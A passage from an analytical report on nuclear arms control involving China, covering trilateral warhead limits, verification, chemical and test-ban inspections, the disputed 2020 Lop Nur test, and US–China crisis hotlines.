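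Secrecy is easier to justify for a small force than for a large one. If a surprise attack destroyed 90% of China's 620 warheads and missile defences could stop 30 of the rest, China could retaliate with 32. If inspections helped the attacker find and destroy another 5% of the total, 31 would survive and only one would get through. These percentages are invented, but they show why Beijing links openness to missile defence. However, because American planners cannot see what China has, they prepare for the worst. Secrecy also protects China less than it did, because much of its force's recent growth is in silos that satellites can photograph.

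The United States bases its case for including China on the growth of China's arsenal. RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026) cites SIPRI figures of between 100 and 200 Chinese warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026. The Pentagon projects more than 1,000 by 2030. The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* describes how China's plans have cast doubt on the old assumption that a force able to deter Moscow could deter anyone else. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that the United States can no longer credibly protect both itself and its allies under New START's limits.

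The growth has been uneven, however. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimated that China had about 410 warheads in 2023 and about 600 in early 2025, which implies some 95 new warheads a year, but the next year's increase was only about 20. China would have to return to roughly 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. That is plausible, since it has already built the silos, and it is a reason to seek a limit soon, while a ceiling could still be well below 1,000. But the Americans have not said publicly what they would give in exchange, and Beijing cannot be expected to share their wish to stay ahead of China.

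### Three arsenals under one set of limits

Two rivals can settle on equality. With three, each may worry that the other two will act together. Call the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals A, B and C. If the United States insists on matching both of the others combined, it demands

A ≥ B + C

If Russia insists on the same, it demands

B ≥ A + C

Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined (A ≥ B + C), and Russia wants at least as many as the United States and China combined (B ≥ A + C). Adding the two gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, so C ≤ 0. Both demands can be met only if China has no nuclear weapons. If both governments tried anyway, with China at 620 warheads, the United States would need at least 5,020 to match today's Russian and Chinese totals. Russia would then need 5,640, and the United States would need 6,260 in response.

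Neither government states its requirement so crudely. A country deters an attack with the weapons that would survive it, so it doesn't need to match every enemy warhead. Russia is also on good terms with China and does not count Chinese weapons as a threat. But a milder version of the problem remains. If the United States and Russia each held 4,050 warheads, the average of their present stockpiles, each would have 87% as many warheads as the other two countries combined. With China at 1,000, the figure would fall to 80%, and with three equal arsenals, to 50%. As China builds more warheads, equality with Russia gives the United States less security.

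The simplest rules for a three-way limit run into objections when applied to current stockpiles:

| Rule | United States | Russia | China | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling at the US level | 3,700 | 3,700 | up to 3,700 | United States: China could grow sixfold |
| Equal ceiling at China's level | 620 | 620 | 620 | United States and Russia: cuts of 83% and 86% |
| Freeze | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | China: permanent inferiority |
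| Cut of one half | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 | China: a force that might not survive an attack |

Fu offered an equal ceiling at China's level in 2020, and one at the American level would allow the parity that Billingslea ruled out. A compromise ceiling of 1,000 would require the United States to give up 2,700 warheads and Russia 3,400, while China could add 380, about what the Pentagon expects it to add anyway. A freeze would suit Washington better but would preserve Russia's 700-warhead lead. Halving every arsenal would keep the ratios the same, but a small force loses more security than a large one when it shrinks. Both a freeze and a proportional cut also require a starting figure, which China has never published.

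A treaty could also set unequal ceilings. The 1922 naval treaty limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted its lower limit at first but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty. China might accept a lower ceiling than the United States and Russia if it got something in return, such as limits on missile defence.

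The countries also disagree about who should act first. Beijing wants the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals first and promises to join later. But as those arsenals shrink, China's matters more to both of them. China's 620 warheads now equal about 17% of the American stockpile. If the United States cut to 1,850 and China grew to 1,000, the figure would be 54%. Washington therefore wants binding limits on China before it makes deep cuts.

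### Punishing one cheat without releasing the other party

Under a two-party treaty, a country that discovers cheating can leave and rebuild its own forces, but leaving a three-party treaty also frees the country that has complied. If the United States, Russia and China had all accepted a ceiling of 1,000 and Russia secretly exceeded it, the United States might withdraw to match Russia. China could then no longer rely on any American limit and would have good reason to build as well.

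Washington might therefore hesitate, and Moscow, expecting this, would be more tempted to cheat. An extra term in Coe and Vaynman's two-state model gives an idea of the effect. Let *q* be the probability that detected cheating actually leads to punishment. The condition under which B keeps the bargain becomes

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*qS* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

With the same invented values as before and the smaller prize of 25, the other side must be able to detect 22% of attempts if punishment is certain (*q* = 1). The requirement rises to 55% if punishment follows only half the time, and to 72% if it follows 40% of the time. The inspected state in that example could tolerate only 60%, so at 72% a deal that would have worked between two countries fails, even though the weapons and the inspectors are the same.

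Separate American treaties with Russia and China would not remove the difficulty. An American missile built in answer to Russia can also reach China, so the United States would have to break its promise to China to punish a Russian violation. A limited right of response would help more. The 1930 naval treaty let a party build beyond its cap if construction by a country outside the limits threatened its security, but the other parties could then increase their own fleets in proportion. A modern clause could restrict the increase to the size of the violation. China would still face more American weapons because of a Russian violation, but it would know how many more to expect.

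### A shared ceiling of 700 launchers

Counting launchers instead of warheads avoids some of these objections. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, cited by ECFR, notes that China would be unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. ECFR suggests that China might therefore accept a voluntary three-way promise to stay within that limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a US research institute, had earlier proposed a formal treaty limiting the three countries' missile launchers and bombers.

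The proposal has advantages. Neither China nor the United States, which had 662 deployed missiles and bombers in 2023, would need to dismantle anything. All three countries would have the same ceiling, and China would not have to accept formal inferiority or reveal how many warheads it owns. The ceiling would also be the first numerical limit on Chinese nuclear forces.

A limit of 700 missiles would not limit warheads. A country could put one or several warheads on each missile, and the United States and Russia have far more warheads in storage than China does. The limit would also do little to slow China, which could keep building until it reached 700. The most serious resistance might come from Washington, where the National Institute for Public Policy and others already regard New START's limits as too low for a world with two large rivals.

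Experts differ over how well the parties could check such a promise. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German specialists, judged that Washington and Moscow could probably monitor each other's launcher limits by satellite, but not the warhead limit. ECFR warns that a three-way version could become unstable without formal verification. Both judgements are reasonable, because the Americans and Russians learned about each other's forces through decades of inspections, while China has many missiles on trucks and new silos that may or may not contain missiles. New START's other ceiling, 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, would be easier to check because an analyst could count a silo from a photograph without knowing whether it was loaded. The United States was already at that limit in 2023, and by Lewis's estimate China would be well below it.

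### Britain and France

According to TASS, Ryabkov sees "no alternative" to including Britain and France in any talks that go beyond Moscow and Washington. The United States, Britain and France together stockpile about 4,215 warheads, slightly fewer than Russia alone, so today the demand looks more political than military. It would be more serious after deep cuts. If Russia and the United States each went down to 1,000 warheads, the 515 held by Britain and France would give the Western side about 50% more than Russia.

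Britain and France have a stronger case than China that their arsenals are too small for such talks, since China already has more warheads than the two of them combined. ECFR argues that joining a launcher limit would not really constrain British and French forces and might help persuade China to take part. It also describes a European fear that the United States will make concessions over Ukraine in exchange for Russian cooperation on arms control.

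A five-power forum would suit China in some respects. China prefers the P5 process to three-way talks, and it can pursue a no-first-use agreement among all five powers only there. Britain and France have also moved slightly, joining the United States on 21 May 2026 in urging all five NPT nuclear-weapon states to hold talks on strategic stability, transparency and risk reduction. All five governments now support some form of five-way talks, but the three Western powers want them to make China more open, China wants a no-first-use pledge, and Russia wants the talks to cover British and French weapons.

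## What inspection China has accepted: the chemical weapons and nuclear test treaties

China does not let foreigners inspect its nuclear weapons, but it has let foreign inspectors into its chemical plants since the late 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans making, owning or using chemical weapons. Its rules are the same for every member, unlike those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their nuclear weapons. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague with 192 member states, according to OPCW (2017).

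When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared no stockpile. According to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*, it declared small plants for making chemical warfare agents, which it has since destroyed under verification. China also reports on its chemical industry every year. The government's compliance report for 2016, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, puts the number of declared facilities at 1,347, or 26% of the world total. According to a chapter on *Submission of National Declarations to OPCW*, China also declares its programme of defence against chemical weapons and a laboratory at its Chemical Defence Institute. The laboratory makes small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no use except as weapons.

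The Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 260 inspections by June 2011, and China counted 467 by the end of 2016. Of these 467 inspections, 107 concerned chemical weapons that the Japanese army had abandoned in China, and most of the rest were visits to industrial plants.

### How a chemical inspection works

The convention sorts chemicals into schedules according to the danger they pose, and the schedule determines how much warning a plant gets.

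| Site | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Visits in China, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plants (weapon ingredients with some commercial uses) | 48 hours | 96 hours | 8 |
| Schedule 3 plants (chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene) | 120 hours | 24 hours | 7 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 13 |
| Any site, at another member's demand | 12 hours | 84 hours | 0 |

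At a Schedule 2 plant, staff brief the inspectors and show them round. The team compares the equipment and production records with China's declaration, checks whether any of the chemical has gone missing, and looks for signs that the plant could be making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors can also take samples, as a team did once in China in 2016.

Managed access protects the rest of the plant's business. Staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit the analysis of a sample to checking for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so a test on a new pesticide can show that it is not a nerve agent without revealing its formula. At a large site, the host may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to inspect instead of all of them. The convention sets out these measures most fully for inspections on demand, but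 hosts protect trade secrets in similar ways during routine visits. A host that closes off a room must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing forbidden happens there.

These visits are a real concession, but a fairly small one. In 2016 inspectors made 20 visits to Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, the most that the convention allows in one country in a year, however large its industry. Including Schedule 2 plants, they made 28 industrial visits. At that rate they would reach an average facility among the 1,347 about once every 48 years, although they go to Schedule 2 plants more often. They also choose only from plants that China has declared, so a secret weapons factory would not be on their list.

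### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention allows challenge inspections to deal with secret factories. Any member can demand an inspection of any place, declared or undeclared, civilian or military, in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Only the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

The host can delay the inspection, however. It may propose a different perimeter, and it has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let the inspectors inside. Even with the minimum notice, the host may therefore have five days to clean up, although the inspectors can watch the exits while they wait. Once they are inside, the host can use every form of managed access.

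No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The usual explanations concern the accuser's risks more than the host's objections. An accuser needs good intelligence to choose the right building, and its demand may show the host where that intelligence came from. If the inspectors find nothing, the host can claim to have been cleared, even if it removed the evidence before they arrived. The host may also demand an inspection in return.

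In 1993, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it and eventually let Saudi officials search the cargo in a Saudi port, with American experts advising them. The officials found none of the chemicals, and Beijing demanded an apology.

The United States has since made its accusations in reports. In the 2000s the State Department alleged that China had kept the ability to use its industry to make chemical weapons. In the early 2020s it declined to certify China's compliance, citing research on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons. China rejects such charges. *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion article from the state broadcaster CGTN, cites China's declarations and more than 300 inspections as proof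 of good faith. But routine inspections cannot settle the dispute, because they cover declared plants and the United States is concerned about research that may be happening elsewhere. Even a challenge inspection might not help much, since a laboratory working on an antidote can look much like one working on a weapon.

The US law that put the convention into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. China could cite that law if it blocked a challenge inspection.

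### Listening for a nuclear test

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 but has not ratified it. It had tested a nuclear weapon on 8 June that year, during the final stage of the negotiations, and several delegations expressed regret (United Nations, *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint*, 1996). The treaty will take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, list six that have signed (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States says it is not pursuing ratification.

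The treaty's monitoring network runs anyway, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified (CTBTO, 2026). It is run by the treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. As described in CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2021), the full network has 170 seismic stations to record shock waves in the ground, 11 hydroacoustic stations for sound in the oceans and 60 infrasound stations for low-frequency sound in the air. These stations can detect an event and show roughly where it happened. Another 80 stations, supported by 16 laboratories, sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

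Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes partly by the waves they produce. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and makes strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes strong shear waves too. Analysts can usually tell the two apart if enough stations record the event clearly. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied a magnitude 4.8 event close to China's test site and found that its signals were more like those of past earthquakes than past tests.

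China has agreed to host 12 of the 337 facilities in the nuclear test ban treaty's monitoring network. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists six seismic stations, three radionuclide stations, two infrasound stations and a planned laboratory. Six of the 12 are certified: the main seismic stations at Lanzhou and Hailar, the infrasound station at Kunming, and the radionuclide stations at Beijing, Lanzhou and Guangzhou. None of the 12 is in Xinjiang, the western region that contains China's nuclear test site, Lop Nur.

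China was slow to share data from its monitoring stations. Until 2013 none of them was connected to Vienna, according to Scoop, a New Zealand news site. The South China Morning Post reported that China had been especially wary of releasing radionuclide data, which it has no legal duty to provide before the treaty takes effect. The first station was certified in December 2016, and CTBTO's *Four more IMS stations certified in China* records four more certifications within a year. CTBTO reported that when its head visited Beijing, he met a general from the Central Military Commission as well as the foreign minister, so the armed forces evidently had a say in the stations.

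If the nuclear test ban treaty took effect, members could also request an inspection on the ground, covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. China helped to set that threshold in 1996 by objecting to a simple majority.

### The alleged test of 22 June 2020

In August 2019 the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, but did not call them a violation. The department's April 2025 report expressed concern about China's moratorium on testing without mentioning any test in 2020, as The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, pointed out. In October 2025, Trump said the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

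On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, directly accused China of carrying out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of muffling them to escape detection. He told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had also prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". The text of his statement, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), gives no yield for the June 2020 test.

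On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

The CTBTO was more cautious. On 6 February its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February he said it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. The statements are compatible because detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. The network can identify tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that.

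A formula that seismologists derived from Soviet tests in Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of how far below:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The formula gives a magnitude of 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion. This is consistent with Kitov's (2026) estimate, in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*, that the CTBTO's catalogue for the region is complete only from about magnitude 4.0. Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tonnes. The formula assumes a device packed tightly into hard rock, and it is less reliable for such small events.

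Muffling, or decoupling, means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, so that the pressure spreads over the walls and less of the energy goes into seismic waves. According to Kitov, a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide roughly one kiloton, and seismic stations outside the Soviet Union did not detect a Soviet test in such a cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 US National Academies study that put the largest recorded reduction in the seismic signal at a factor of 70, in salt, with 20 to 40 for hard rock. Kitov reports that chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities reduced the signal by a factor of only 5 to 10. A signal that looks like 5 tonnes could therefore come from 25 to 50 tonnes in a tunnel, 100 to 200 tonnes in a well-made rock cavity, or about 350 tonnes in salt.

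Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake, while Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. If China used the same kind of rock again, the lower decoupling factors are more likely. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock.

Independent analysts have not been able to determine whether the alleged test took place. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal with strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Kitov searched three days of data for signals resembling those of earlier events, a method that can lower the detection threshold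 about tenfold. He found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June, where the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin had one. Most occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industry, but the alleged test also falls within those hours.

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant change, but the site is large and an underground test might not leave visible traces.

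The public evidence does not justify Yeaw's confidence. It depends heavily on one station, and the CTBTO's approximate positions for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. That distance is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although positions calculated from such weak signals can be very inaccurate. American intelligence agencies may have better evidence that they have not published, but other governments have little reason to trust Washington's claim while it is considering tests of its own.

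China has consistently denied the charge. Its foreign ministry called it "completely groundless" and a pretext for American testing, and its ambassador in Geneva said China had always kept its promise to suspend tests. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that Beijing did not comment on the seismic events themselves. According to Newsday, Yeaw also said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its Nevada site. Closer stations would have made it much easier for China to clear itself if it was innocent.

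Small tests can be useful to a weapons programme. According to the National Academies study, explosions below 100 tonnes help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, and those between 100 tonnes and a kiloton can help to improve warheads. Experts disagree about which explosions the treaty bans. Liang says the negotiators all understood it to forbid any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, while Rodgers and Bermudez argue that governments never agreed on a definition.

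Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the Chinese, Russian and American test sites. Inspectors might find a cavity or traces of radioactivity, though this gets harder each year. Construction at the Chinese site would prove little on its own, because work at the Russian and American sites is just as intense, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of muffled testing that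 the United States accuses China of.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires these checks, known as safeguards, only in states without nuclear weapons. China has nuclear weapons, so its safeguards agreement is voluntary. China offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The IAEA has inspected only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant built with Russian equipment.

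In 2002 China also became the first of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to bring an additional protocol into force. In countries without nuclear weapons, such a protocol gives inspectors more information and access to look for undeclared nuclear work. China's version mainly commits it to report its nuclear trade and cooperation with those countries, which helps the International Atomic Energy Agency check them. It does not open Chinese weapons sites to inspectors, and safeguards at a few civilian plants could not show how much material China's weapons programme has.

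### Where China draws the line

China has accepted intrusive inspections where many states follow the same rules, an international body sends the inspectors and the sites are civilian, so the claim that it will not accept them is too broad. It has not let inspectors from rival states into strategic military sites. This pattern is inferred from a handful of cases, and the three favourable conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to say which matters most.

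The test ban treaty shows that equal rules and an international inspectorate are not enough to get China to accept inspection. China would face the same inspections as every other member, yet it has not ratified the treaty and, if Yeaw is right, it keeps even seismic stations well away from Lop Nur. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States has not ratified the treaty either, so China can delay without having to explain why.

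There are two possible counterexamples. Japanese teams have been working in China on the abandoned weapons since at least 2008, and NTI puts the number of munitions at the largest site, Haerbaling, at about 670,000. Japan is a rival, but its teams work under Chinese supervision and are clearing up Japan's own weapons, so they are not looking for Chinese violations. The laboratory at the Chemical Defence Institute is a better counterexample, because it does military work and is open to OPCW inspection, but it is small and its declared purpose is defence.

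A 1997 border agreement fits the inference least well. In it, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to limit their forces within 100 kilometres of China's borders with the other four, and to inspect one another. Foreign officers could therefore inspect Chinese troops directly, without an international inspectorate. But relations among the five were improving, and the limits applied to conventional forces near the border.

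Beijing therefore seems to care more about what an inspector could learn than about who sends the inspector. This fits the transparency–security trade-off, since an inspector at a pesticide factory or a border garrison would learn much less that could help in a first strike than one at a missile base. It does not settle whether China would accept inspections of data centres, which are civilian buildings whose contents it may regard as strategic.

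## Hotlines, launch notices and unofficial talks between rivals

China should find hotlines and launch notices easier to accept than inspections, because a government making a telephone call reveals only what it chooses to say. Diplomats call these steps risk reduction measures, because they lower the chance of an accidental war without limiting anyone's weapons. China has agreed to several with the United States, but it has tended to stop using them when relations are bad and the measures matter most.

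### What Washington and Moscow built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link between their capitals. It carried only text, because speech is easier to misinterpret. Each leader wrote in his own language, and the receiving side translated the messages. According to FAS, the United States held that leaders should generally keep the link for crises moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called it "a limited but practical step forward". The Republican Party's 1964 platform complained that he had opened a hotline with a sworn enemy before opening one with a friend.

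The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, a US carrier sent aircraft towards it, and Washington used the line to tell Moscow why. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention.

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions in an agreed code, and avoid simulating attacks on each other's ships. It did not restrict where either navy could sail. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the latest incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

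The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened on 1 April 1988, made communication routine. The American centre is a secured room on the seventh floor of the State Department, staffed day and night. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), the American and Russian duty officers test the line by contacting each other every two hours. Most messages are notifications that treaties require. The parties agreed the formats in advance, so an officer reporting a missile's movement fills in a type, a place and a date. The other side can translate such a message quickly and is unlikely to misread it, and nobody has to make a political decision to send it.

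Message traffic grew with the number of treaties. FAS counts 1,800 messages supporting two agreements in 1988, and 15,000 supporting 20 agreements in 1997, or about 40 a day. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* lists Russian, French, German, Spanish and Italian, but not Chinese, as the languages from which the American centre was translating incoming messages by 2012.

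Either side can also send messages that no treaty requires, which a 1988 White House statement calls "good will" notifications. ECFR notes that the Americans used the centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that their defensive alert was not aimed at Russia. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centres have proved their worth, but admit that the centres' contribution is hard to measure. The 2001 case is good evidence for this argument, because American forces had raised their alert level and Moscow could see it. The message also went through an office that Russian officers had dealt with every day for 13 years.

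### The American and Chinese record since 1998

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin set up a direct line between their offices in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Clinton said the bombing was a mistake and tried to telephone Jiang, who did not take his call for several days.

The two militaries also signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998. It committed officers to meet regularly about safety at sea and in the air, but unlike the 1972 agreement it gave captains and pilots no rules to follow. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members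 for 11 days, until Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing.

China accepted rules 13 years later, in 2014, when the two militaries signed one memorandum on behaviour during encounters and another on giving notice of major military activities. In 2015 they added an annex on encounters in the air. A crisis communications working group followed in October 2020. The South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reported that it met amid unfounded rumours that Donald Trump planned to attack Chinese-held islands. Two days after that meeting began, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. Milley later told Congress that he had acted on intelligence that the Chinese were worried about an attack. The call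 is probably the best example of a US–China military channel working as intended.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In protest, Beijing cancelled talks between regional commanders, the regular defence policy talks and the maritime consultations. According to TopNews Philippines' *The China-US military chill*, military attachés could still meet officials in both capitals, and ship and aircraft crews still spoke to each other by radio, often professionally, though less so at tense moments.

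The freeze also applied in emergencies. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

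Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023. High-level meetings could not resume at once because Xi had removed his defence minister the month before without naming a replacement, as the Daily Caller's *What's The Big Deal About Restoring Military Communication With China?* (2023) pointed out. China suspended nuclear consultations with the United States in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but military contacts continued, and an American and a Chinese regional commander spoke by video that September.

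After Trump returned to office, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met China's Dong Jun in Malaysia and announced that they would set up military channels. Hürriyet Daily News' *US seeks to reboot military channels with China* noted that such channels had existed for years but had at times fallen out of use. The two militaries met more often in 2026. The maritime group met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, and the crisis communication group held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In late August the American commander in the Pacific, Samuel Paparo, met Yang Zhibin, whose command covers Taiwan, in the first contact at that level in two years.

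### The memorandum of September 2026

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. The leaders also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called the Chinese statement "light on details". The White House left the military memorandum off its list of results, and by 27 September the Pentagon had not confirmed it. Taiwan's United Daily News (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Beijing had not said whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define which events would trigger a call.

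In mid-November the two governments were still negotiating. Kommersant (2026), also relaying the Hong Kong newspaper, reported that China had proposed the memorandum and was keen to finish it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language daily published in the United States, reported that one person with knowledge of the talks had told the newspaper the Americans were divided over how far to go in working with China. For years Washington had asked for crisis channels and Beijing had delayed, but on this document at least, China was the more eager side.

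The existing groups are also too junior to deal with a blockade of Taiwan or a nuclear alert, though their officers can deal with a near miss between two aircraft. In May 2026 NCAFP (2026), a New York organisation that runs unofficial talks, urged the two governments to revive a senior channel like the one between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and the Chinese diplomat Wang Yi. A memorandum between the militaries would not replace such a channel, because political leaders would make the decisions in a serious crisis.

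| Purpose | Washington and Moscow | Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency line between leaders | Since 1963 | Since 1998 |
| Safety of ships and aircraft | Rules and yearly reviews since 1972 | Consultations since 1998, rules since 2014 |
| Notice of missile launches | At least 24 hours, by agreement, since 1988 | Voluntary; a few hours in 2026 |
| Linked centres with staff day and night | Since 1988 | None |

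### Why Beijing stops answering

American officials see a crisis channel as protection for both sides, needed most when relations are worst. Austin said in June 2023 that dialogue was "not a reward but a necessity". Chinese officials tend to treat military contact as something that good relations make possible. In 2023 they wanted signs of "mutual respect" first, including fewer American patrols off China's coast and an end to arms sales to Taiwan. They also wanted Washington to lift its sanctions on Li Shangfu, who had succeeded Wei as defence minister. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, compared the sanctions to "a tiger that blocks the path". On this view, breaking off talks is one of the few ways China can punish Washington for a visit or an arms sale without using force.

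Beijing also objects that the safety rules might encourage more American patrols. American ships and planes patrol near China, while Chinese ones rarely patrol near the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon values a surveillance flight at 1 and the harm from a collision at 1,000. It will fly only where the chance of a collision is below one in 1,000. If rules of behaviour cut the risk on some route from one in 500 to one in 2,000, flying there becomes worthwhile, so China faces more flights even though each is less likely to end in a collision. Li said in Singapore in 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

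There is only modest evidence for this fear. The United States was flying such missions in 2001, when there were no rules, and it has never suggested that it would stop without them. The rules have not restrained Chinese pilots much either. The Pentagon recorded a sharp rise in risky Chinese manoeuvres near American aircraft from the autumn of 2021, seven years after the memorandum on encounters and almost a year before Beijing cut off talks. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told the Daily Caller that open channels were necessary but would not dissuade China from reckless manoeuvres. Channels are more likely to limit the damage after an accident than to prevent one.

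Washington has not always followed its own principle. It suspended military contacts after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, cut them back after the 2001 collision, and in 2023 kept the sanctions on Li although they were blocking the talks it wanted. Some calls may also have gone unanswered simply because Chinese officers need approval from the party leadership before they discuss an incident with foreigners, and the leadership had not decided what to say in the first hours. In that case, another telephone line would not shorten the delay. United Daily News similarly says the real test of the new memorandum will be whether commanders have the authority to use it.

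Moscow had stronger reasons than Beijing to keep its channels open. Its navy sailed close to American ships all over the world, so rules at sea protected Soviet crews too. The risk reduction centres also carried the treaty data Moscow wanted about American missiles.

### Warning others before a missile test

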